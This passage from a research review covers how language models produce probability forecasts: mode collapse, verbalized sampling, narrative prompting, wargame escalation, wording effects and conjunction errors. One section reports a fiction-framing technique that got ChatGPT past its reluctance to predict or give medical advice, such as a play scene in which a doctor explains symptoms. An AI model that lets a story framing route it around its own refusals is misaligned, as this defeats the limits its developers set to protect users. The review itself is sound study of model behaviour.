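*r*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + *α* · log *π*₀(*x*),

where *u* is how good the answer really is, *π*₀ is its probability under the base model and *α* is how much raters favor typical text. They leave room for random noise as well.

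To estimate *α*, they used a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same request and rated equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated *α* at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. But the more typical answers may also have been clearer, even when they were no more correct, in which case *α* partly reflects a legitimate preference.

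Substituting this reward into the earlier formula for training with a drift penalty, whose strength is *β*, gives

*π*(*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*x*)^*γ* · exp(*u*(*x*) / *β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α* / *β*.

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power *γ* changes their relative probabilities. Since *γ* is greater than 1 whenever *α* is positive, common answers become more common at the expense of rare ones.

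Suppose a story has four equally good endings, and a base model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, *γ* is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Even a slight preference for typical text can have a large effect if the drift penalty is small, because *α* is divided by *β*.

Typicality bias favors typical text, which can describe rare events, so it doesn't necessarily counteract reporting bias. The newspaper example has 300 articles about collapses for every 200 about early elections. If a base model named them in that 3-to-2 ratio when asked for a surprise, cubing would make the ratio 27 to 8. About 77% of the answers would then name a collapse, although early elections happen four times as often. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how the two biases could reinforce each other.

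Typicality bias is unlikely to be the only cause of narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of one model's poems at successive stages of training, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked directly for a poem, the model scored 20.8% after learning from example answers and 10.8% after training on people's preferences. The larger drop in percentage points came before the preference training that the theory describes.

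Training can also widen the range of a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched, then trained four small models on real survey responses. Before training, three of the four had median match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those in the surveys. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and training corrected that too. The result depends on the training data, and developers of assistants usually choose example answers for their helpfulness, not to represent everything people might say.

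### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling to recover some of the lost variety without retraining. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each.

The idea is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever the user requests. If the user asks for one joke, that response is the best-known joke. If the user asks for a list, it is several different jokes, and if the user asks for a list with probabilities, it is something that resembles the spread of jokes in the model's training text. A typical distribution contains more variety than a typical joke, so the model can offer more varied jokes while still giving a typical response.

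Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, according to an automatic measure. People also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

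For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, while adding probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to each of a set of simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked only for the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

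A user who asks a language model for forecasts with probabilities could easily misread the numbers. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten tries, its numbers closely matched how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of training text, which is a good result for recovering variety. But if "probability" means the same thing in a request for political predictions, a 15% beside "the government collapses" might reflect how often people write about collapses rather than how likely one is.

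The version of the prompt meant for unusual answers tells the model to choose answers that each have a probability below 10%. A model could comply by finding unlikely outcomes, or by writing a small number next to a likely one. As with any request for a surprise, the user should ask for each event's probability in a separate, plain question.

### The most common unusual answer

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how strongly models agree when many answers are valid. Parikh asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, a tool or a flower, using 96 prompts with up to eight tries at each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

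Agreement is easier to measure between one-word answers, which either match or don't, than between longer ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of the similarity researchers have measured between models' longer answers arises because the answers respond to the same prompt.

People also favor certain examples, but less strongly. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first examples that US undergraduates gave in a survey from around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. For trees, for instance, 31% of the students named oak first. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so the two tasks weren't identical.

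The models weren't simply choosing the most common word. In only 14 of the 96 categories was their favorite answer also the one that appears most often in general text. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables. (How often a word appears in text isn't the same as how often people offer it as an example, so this doesn't rule out every influence of frequency.)

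Much of the agreement appeared early in post-training. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, 23% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. Training on example answers raised this to 54%, and later stages raised it only to 57%. The base model had already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Training on examples concentrated more probability on the common answer without raising that share.

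In an earlier round of the census, Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit". They gave 12 different answers, compared with four when asked just for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The three most common fruits made up 84% of the answers.

Asking for something unusual changed the answers and made them more varied. But most models switched from a typical fruit to a typical example of an unusual fruit, so someone who wanted a fruit they had never heard of probably wouldn't have got one. This was a single question about fruit, and Parikh didn't ask people the same question, so we can't tell whether people would have agreed with each other any less than the models did.

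Even when nobody had asked for anything unusual, models that avoided the obvious answer often gave the same second choice. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Parikh could turn reasoning off in 25 of the models, and 22 of those gave more conventional answers with their normal reasoning settings than with reasoning off.

### Would surprising forecasts be stock forecasts?

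These results suggest that many assistants would answer a request for a surprising prediction with the same few events, though none of these studies asked for surprising forecasts.

*IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts meant to encourage creativity made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas of different models stayed alike and skewed heavily toward digital technology. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) also found that stories by ten models resembled each other more than human stories did. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor raising the temperature changed this much.

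*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) comes closest to forecasting. The researchers asked these older models for scenarios about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050. None of the models produced noticeably different scenarios for the three dates, even though they could see their earlier answers. They apparently drew on a general picture of the future that depended little on the year requested. The researchers didn't ask for anything surprising, and newer models might do better.

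Forecasts will probably vary more than answers to "name a fruit", because a question about a particular government gives the model far more to work with, especially if the assistant can search recent news. Users who ask about different countries should get different answers, but those answers could still come from a short list of familiar surprises, such as a snap election, a scandal or a sudden resignation.

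A stock surprise can still be a good forecast. An early election may well be the most likely notable event, in which case every assistant should name it. But it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as confirmation. Parikh points out that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. If all three predict an early election when asked for a surprise, that may show only that it is the stock answer to requests for surprising political predictions.

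## Does wrapping a forecast in a story make it less accurate?

A user who asks for a gripping account of a government's year may get a forecast within the plot, for example when a character mentions that the prime minister resigned in June. With a narrative prompt, the user deliberately asks the model to make its prediction inside a piece of fiction. Two studies compared such prompts with direct questions and reached opposite conclusions. In one, stories made ChatGPT far better at predicting Oscar winners, while in the other, a film script made 11 of 12 models worse at forecasting the news.

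### Oscar winners in fiction

*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested ChatGPT's predictions in the spring of 2023, using events from 2022 that came after its training data ended in September 2021. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Oscar and asked who was most likely to win. The narrative prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the presenter announce the winner. Research assistants gave each prompt to each model 100 times.

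| Award and actual winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

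Each percentage is the share of answers that named the winner, not a probability that GPT-4 stated. The percentages cover only five awards at one ceremony, however many times the assistants repeated each prompt. If we take the name GPT-4 gave most often as its prediction, it got four of the five awards right when asked for a story. When asked directly, it got at least two right, Best Actor and Best Supporting Actress.

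Stories could also make a model more consistently wrong. GPT-3.5 wrongly named J. K. Simmons as the supporting actor winner in 83% of its stories, but in only 21% of its direct answers. For Best Actress, it wrongly favored Kristen Stewart in direct answers (68%) and Olivia Colman in stories (69%).

### How much of the gain came from avoiding refusals?

The direct question scored badly partly because the models often avoided answering it. When asked about Best Actor, GPT-3.5 declined to predict 28 times and gave several names 55 times. The other 17 answers all named Smith, who won. Among answers that picked one person, the stories were therefore no more accurate than the direct question.

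Refusals explain less of the difference for GPT-4. Only 26 of its direct answers about Best Actor named a single person, and 19 of those (73%) named Smith, as did every story that named a single winner. For Best Actress, GPT-4 refused to answer directly 40 times, and about 22% of its other direct answers named Chastain, compared with 42% of its stories. So the stories did improve GPT-4's choices, but by less than the figures in the table imply.

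Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT reluctant to predict, because the company's rules restricted medical and financial advice and real-money gambling. Asking for fiction seemed to get around this reluctance. ChatGPT wouldn't say what might be wrong with a user who had a headache and blood in the urine, but it would write a scene for a play in which a doctor explained the possible causes to a patient with those symptoms. They also considered that storytelling might improve prediction in some other way, and said they could only speculate about which explanation was right.

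Their own follow-up provides some evidence that the story's advantage disappears once GPT-3.5 answers the direct question. In May 2024 they repeated the test with a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in January 2022, two months before the ceremony. It named Smith in every direct answer and every story. It named Chastain in 52% of direct answers and 53% of stories, and never named *CODA* in either.

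The updated GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, so it only had to recall the winners, but it named *CODA* in just 2% of direct answers, compared with 100% of stories. Direct questions can evidently fail to retrieve something in the training data, so the 2023 stories may have drawn on leaked results. Pham and Cunningham had checked for leaks by asking about lottery numbers, a basketball championship and the top films of early 2022, and both models failed. Also, if the 2023 version of GPT-4 had already learned the Oscar results, its stories would probably have named *CODA* much more often than 18% of the time.

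The researchers also asked about US inflation and unemployment. Both models refused every direct request, so there were no direct forecasts to compare with the stories. The accuracy of the stories depended on who was speaking. When an unnamed economist gave the figures in a lecture, they were mostly wrong. When Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave them in a speech, GPT-4's unemployment figures were close together and their range included the true rate in every month. Its inflation figures were much more spread out, with the middle 90% of answers for October 2021 running from 2.5% to 6.25%.

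Changing the speaker adds no evidence about the economy, so at least part of the difference came from the fiction. Adding real evidence to the prompt didn't reliably improve accuracy either. When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an embargo on Russian oil and gas, the fictional Powell's inflation figures became lower and less accurate.

### News events in a film script

Lu used 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, each with the same news summaries under both framings. The models would answer these questions when asked directly, except for nine about China and Taiwan that the two DeepSeek models refused. The narrative prompt asked for a film script, set just after the question's deadline, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it.

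The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for six of the models, based on the median of five answers to each question. The last two columns come from a second set of 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, to keep out later information.

| Model | 334 questions, direct | 334 questions, script | 130 questions, direct | 130 questions, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
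| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Average of all 12 models | 0.183 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.214 |

Both framings appear to cover the same questions. Lu also reports scores for seven subject areas, and weighting GPT-4.1's by the number of questions in each gives 0.154 for the direct prompt and 0.184 for the script, the same as its overall scores. (The subject scores for o3-pro seem to be the wrong way round.)

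The script made 11 of the 12 models worse on the larger set and 10 of them worse on the smaller one. How much worse any one model got is much less certain. o3 worsened by 0.063 on the larger set but only 0.017 on the smaller, while GPT-4o worsened by 0.006 on the larger set and 0.036 on the smaller. Qwen3-235B's small improvements are well within the range of chance.

Economics questions made up a quarter of the set but about 60% of o3's larger loss. Its score on them went from 0.135 to 0.294, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. On the smaller set, its economics scores were nearly identical under the two framings (0.155 and 0.156). With the script, o3 may have done badly on a group of related questions, such as several about the same inflation figure, rather than on economics in general.

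### Fiction or forced confidence?

Besides setting the forecast in a story, Lu stated in the prompt that the forecasters' models were "NEVER wrong" and that their probabilities reflected what really happened. The probability had to be above 50% if the event had occurred and below 50% if it hadn't. Lu added the strong wording because models otherwise sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts regretted a bad forecast.

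Events with a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, so even a good forecaster is often on the wrong side of 50%. The rules allow an honest "no, our models had it at 30%", but that answer doesn't suit characters who are experts and never wrong. If the model lowers the forecast from 30% to 5% to fit them, its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to about 0.27. If every forecast were off by the same 25 percentage points, the expected score would rise by 0.0625, almost exactly as much as o3's score rose on the larger set.

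Forced confidence can't explain all the results, though. In their scripts, the two Claude models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, so they were underconfident. Something else about the script must have made their forecasts less accurate.

One possible reason the scripts were less accurate is that their prompt gave less guidance. The direct prompt included instructions to look for comparable past cases, start from their base rate, list the arguments on each side and check the result. The script prompt set a limit of under 150 words and didn't include anything about base rates. If the lack of written reasoning were the main cause, GPT-4o should have lost more accuracy than o3, which reasons before it answers under either prompt. GPT-4o did lose more on the smaller set, but it lost far less on the larger one.

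A cleaner test would use three prompts with the same forecasting instructions: a direct prompt, a script with the "never wrong" rule, and a script without it. Comparing the direct prompt with the script without the rule would measure the effect of fiction, and comparing the two scripts would measure the effect of the rule.

Lu's script let the model decide whether the event happened, but a user who asks for a gripping story about a government's collapse has already decided that it does. If the story includes an expert who saw the collapse coming, the model has to give that expert a high probability, whatever the evidence suggests. For a collapse with a 1% chance, forecasting even 51% instead of 1% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.01 to 0.26. Neither study tested a story with a fixed, dramatic ending, but a probability chosen to fit the plot would be a poor guide to the model's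 answer to a plain question.

No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with 2026 models, and the newest model Lu tested came out in June 2025. Repeating the Oscar test would require events that the new models haven't learned about. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome doesn't reliably work. The paper avoids the problem by asking about a conflict that began after the models' training ended.

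### Models playing governments

Other researchers have had models play governments in longer stories about a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In each game, one of five models ran eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate suddenly, occasionally to nuclear war.

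Elbaum and Panter adapted the game for a small model, Mistral-7B, and found that simple changes made the model much less aggressive. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 with the temperature set to 1. Lowering the temperature to almost zero cut the score by 48%, to 3.33. Asking the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting, with the temperature still at 1, cut the score by 57%, to 2.76.

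Each condition had only ten games, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But neither change added any information about the fictional world. If the amount of fighting can halve when the evidence stays the same, it doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to war.

Newer models can also be very aggressive in such games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated its nuclear actions. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

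GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the time limit may not have been the only cause. Still, a deadline with a winner and a loser can make a story more dramatic, and it gave GPT-5.2 a reason to take risks that it usually avoided in open-ended games.

Models look much more restrained when they advise on one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios with a fixed list of options. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

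Part of the contrast with Payne's games comes from their length. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would give a 28% chance of at least one use over 16 independent turns. That is still far below 64%, so the competition, the opponents' behavior or the particular crises must have mattered as well.

Jensen and colleagues also tested more alarming wording. In some versions of a scenario, they added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The test didn't isolate the effect of framing, because a threat to a state's survival is a new fact that could justify a stronger response.

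Changing the country made a bigger difference. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. They gave the same answer in all five tries for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Jensen and colleagues stress that these questions have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether any of the advice was too aggressive.

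### Why a move in a game isn't a forecast

A player chooses a move partly for what it might achieve. A leader who thinks the other side will probably back down may threaten war for that reason. A model's moves therefore show how it plays its role, not what it expects to happen.

Before each move, Payne separately asked the models to predict what their opponent would do next, and they often underestimated its aggression. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than its opponents showed. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. In these cases the models' forecasts were too peaceful, even though their own moves, if read as forecasts, would suggest that they expected nuclear weapons to be used in most crises.

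Even a model that states a sensible probability may not act on it consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines models instructed to act once a probability passes a certain threshold. In weaker models, the actual threshold for acting shifted with changes in wording that should have made no difference. The paper found that capable models' stated probabilities measured their beliefs well, but their actions didn't always fit both those probabilities and their instructions.

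## How far does wording move the probabilities that models state?

Lu's film script changed several things at once, including how much guidance the models received. A user usually changes much less, perhaps a sentence before or after the question. When researchers tried such small changes with ordinary forecasting questions, average accuracy barely moved.

### Thirty-eight versions of one request

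Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, put 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared a plain request for a probability between 0% and 100% with 37 other versions that added to it or reworded it. The table shows how six of the additions changed the Brier score. A minus sign means an improvement.

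| What the request added | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| State a general principle first | −0.011 | −0.015 |
| This forecast is extremely important to me | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 | +0.025 |
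| Propose several answers, then select the best | +0.033 | +0.028 |

The main analysis allows for the fact that answers to the same question, or from the same model, tend to resemble each other. In that analysis, none of the 37 versions improved accuracy by more than chance could explain, and the last two in the table made it worse. In the simpler analysis, the first three in the table also stood out from chance. Even there, the gains were below 0.02, for models that scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on average. (The paper seems to have corrected the main analysis for multiple comparisons twice, but correcting once leads to the same conclusion.)

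The Bayesian prompt resembles the one about past events, since a prior probability is often a base rate, yet the two had opposite effects on accuracy. The Bayesian answers were more extreme, averaging 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. That can't be the whole explanation, because asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the answers more extreme (17.2 points) without making them less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the look of a Bayesian calculation without doing one.

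None of the versions raised or lowered forecasts much overall. The average forecast was 45.3% for the plain request and between 42.7% and 47.9% for the rest. But a shift that matters for rare events can barely change the average Brier score. Raising a correct forecast from 4% to 15% adds only (0.15 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.012 to the expected score. The standard error of each estimate in the main analysis was about 0.0055, so if a prompt had inflated every forecast this much, the study would probably have missed it among 37 comparisons.

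In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising instructions, borrowed longer prompts from other work and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts clearly improved the forecasts. Only one clearly made them worse (+0.023), and it came from human superforecasters. Its instructions were to "be creative" and think of two or three developments that would make the event more or less likely, then estimate the odds given each one before answering.

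Forecasts averaged 50% under that prompt and 38.4% under one that combined the two base-rate instructions. Similarly, Tetlock's experts came to see each possibility as more likely in scenario exercises. But that prompt also included an instruction to work in odds, so the imagined developments may not have caused the difference.

Giving a model the base rate doesn't always help. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models on scientific hypotheses, about half of which were true. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

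### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found larger distortions by asking about both sides of the same event. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still unfamiliar. In separate conversations, they asked each of 16 models how likely the student was to pass and how likely the student was not to pass. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers measured the discrepancy, in percentage points, as

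skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

In one example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a skew of 72 − 80 = −8. Its average skew across all scenarios was +10.0. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average skew, from +4.2 to +16.6, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. They call the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic.

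These labels are misleading, because swapping the two answers leaves the skew unchanged. A model that says 70% for success and 43% for failure has a skew of +13, and so does one that says 43% for success and 70% for failure. A positive skew shows that the model's probabilities for the outcomes named in the questions are too high in total, whether those outcomes are good or bad. Average answers from a smaller set of runs show the problem:

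| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

(Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) Haiku and Gemini count as optimistic even though they rated failure as more likely than success. Cho and Koshiyama recognize the problem for GPT-5.4-mini and attribute its skew to inflation on both sides.

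For surprising predictions, this kind of inflation is more worrying than optimism. A user who asks whether a government will collapse names that outcome in the question, and may get a higher probability of collapse than a user who asks whether the government will survive and subtracts the answer from 100%. The simple version of support theory doesn't predict this difference, because it implies that the judged probabilities of two complementary outcomes add up to 100%.

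Adding ten points to all of GPT-5.4's forecasts would be wrong, though, because Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios where a reasonable estimate would be between 20% and 80%. Their results don't show what happens to a 1% event.

Post-training can raise or lower the skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41. In the smallest Qwen model, the skew moved further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4, so the model's two answers typically added up to less than 80%.

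### One more sentence

Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence of good or bad news to the scenarios. In a favorable version, the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. Good news raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only two models in this test.

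These sentences contain real evidence, so much of the shift may be justified. Moving from 50% to 64% is correct if the sentence is about 1.8 times as likely to be true of students who pass as of students who fail, which seems plausible for correct practice answers. The same evidence would raise the probability of a rare event only from 1% to about 1.8%. We can't tell how much of the 20-point gap is error, because the students are fictional and there is no actual pass rate to compare with.

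Another test does show that models use evidence unreliably. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models series of scenarios in which the evidence became steadily stronger or weaker, so the probability should have moved in one direction. In English, it moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the comparisons.

Changing "a person" in the scenario to "you" or "a close friend" of the user moved the estimates from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by less than two points. This tests framing better than adding good or bad news does, because it gives no evidence about the outcome. The small effect suggests that these models weren't raising the odds to please the user, although the user hadn't asked for good news or anything else in particular.

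Cho and Koshiyama then warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its +10.0 skew. The comparison is rough because they report the change in the average estimate, not the new skew. If estimates of success and failure had each fallen by 3.6 points, the skew would have fallen by about seven points.

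The skew disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, for example that a graduate program accepts 25% of applicants. All the models repeated the stated figures correctly on 15 such items, which required only copying a number or doing simple arithmetic. Someone asking about a government rarely has a probability to supply, and a base rate from past governments still needs adjusting for the present one.

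### Conjunction errors in models

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it, and some early tests found that language models did the same. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 made this error about as often as people do.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models follow a wider set of probability rules. They asked about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, the chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. All four models broke the rules in much the same pattern as people, though the larger models broke them by less.

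Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they had drawn a few imaginary samples and mixed the result with a prior centered on 50%. If *θ* is the underlying probability, *N* the number of samples and *b* the strength of the prior, the average answer is

(*N* · *θ* + *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*).

With 10 samples and a strength of 1, the average answer for a 1% event is 1.1 / 12, or about 9%. If this account were right, models would overstate the chance of rare events even when the user asked a plain question.

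More recent models make fewer conjunction errors. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on 50 items and found error rates between 0% and 10%. Three of the models (Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) made none in English. In another 2026 study, Imannezhad and colleagues found errors in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's. The tests used different items, so the figures don't measure progress precisely, but the newer models' error rates are all much lower than GPT-4's.

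Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on an original version of the task and an edited one. In both, Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version, where it gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%. Jev may have learned the answer to a famous problem without learning the rule behind it.

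Models are also less prone to the error when they judge both statements together. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote new character sketches, such as one of Tomasz, who spends weekends hiking and records every bird he sees. Models estimated the chance that Tomasz drives a truck for a living, and the chance that he both drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. In four model set-ups where Jhang formally tested the difference, the estimate for the combined statement, relative to the single one, was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when models judged the statements in separate conversations than when they judged them together.

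On average, the models didn't commit the fallacy even in separate conversations. One of them gave a 2% chance that Tomasz was a truck driver in a birdwatching club. But someone who asks for a surprising prediction usually sees one detailed story without a simpler version next to it, and Jhang's models gave the detailed statement relatively higher probabilities in that condition.

### The same probability as a gain or a loss

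Two descriptions with the same meaning can lead a model to give different advice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about treatments, investments, careers and legal disputes. Each scenario gave either an action's chance of success, such as 60%, or the equivalent chance of failure, 40%. Seven models then advised for or against the action, or expressed uncertainty.

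The advice changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the scenario gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. The share of changed advice ranged from about 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. In a smaller test, the share fell from 34.2% to 6.7% when the probabilities were restated in one standard form.

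All of these scenarios supplied the probability, so the results don't show that the wording changed any model's estimate. A model could understand that 60% success means 40% failure and still become more cautious when the word "failure" appears. The same could happen when someone asks for advice about the risk that a government will collapse rather than the chance that it will survive.

Jhang tested a similar change on problems with a correct numerical answer. Suppose that 60% of people belong to a group with a 50% success rate and 40% belong to a group with a 40% success rate. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. Another version gives the failure rates, 50% and 60%, but still asks for the overall success rate, so the answer should be the same. Jhang also included problems that require updating a base rate on new evidence, and averaged the results over four models, including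 Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B. All the figures are in percentage points:

| What the request asked for | Error in updating a base rate | Error on success and failure problems | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

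The wording shifted direct answers by about nine points, and writing out the arithmetic eliminated that shift. This works because the problem contains all the information needed to calculate the answer. A question about next year's government doesn't contain that information, so the model could do the arithmetic correctly and still start from a poor estimate.

Asking for several estimates nearly removed the wording effect too, but it increased the errors in updating a base rate. Asking the models to weight their estimates made all three measures 2 to 4 points worse than asking for unweighted ones. Jhang separated the effect of requesting weights from the effect of using them in the average. Using them changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from how the request changed the models' answers.

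In an earlier stage of the study, Jhang ran 45 planned tests of several familiar biases on five newer model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many of the tests compared one direct answer with five weighted estimates. Only 11 tests confirmed an effect, in the predicted direction where Jhang had predicted one. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as important. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates instead of one made it about 10 points less accurate about outcomes it had just been told.

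The effect of irrelevant numbers also varied greatly between models. Jhang showed some models a number from an unrelated random-number generator before asking for an estimate. On a scale where 0 means the number had no influence and 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 with direct answers and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04.

### Do the strongest models resist framing?

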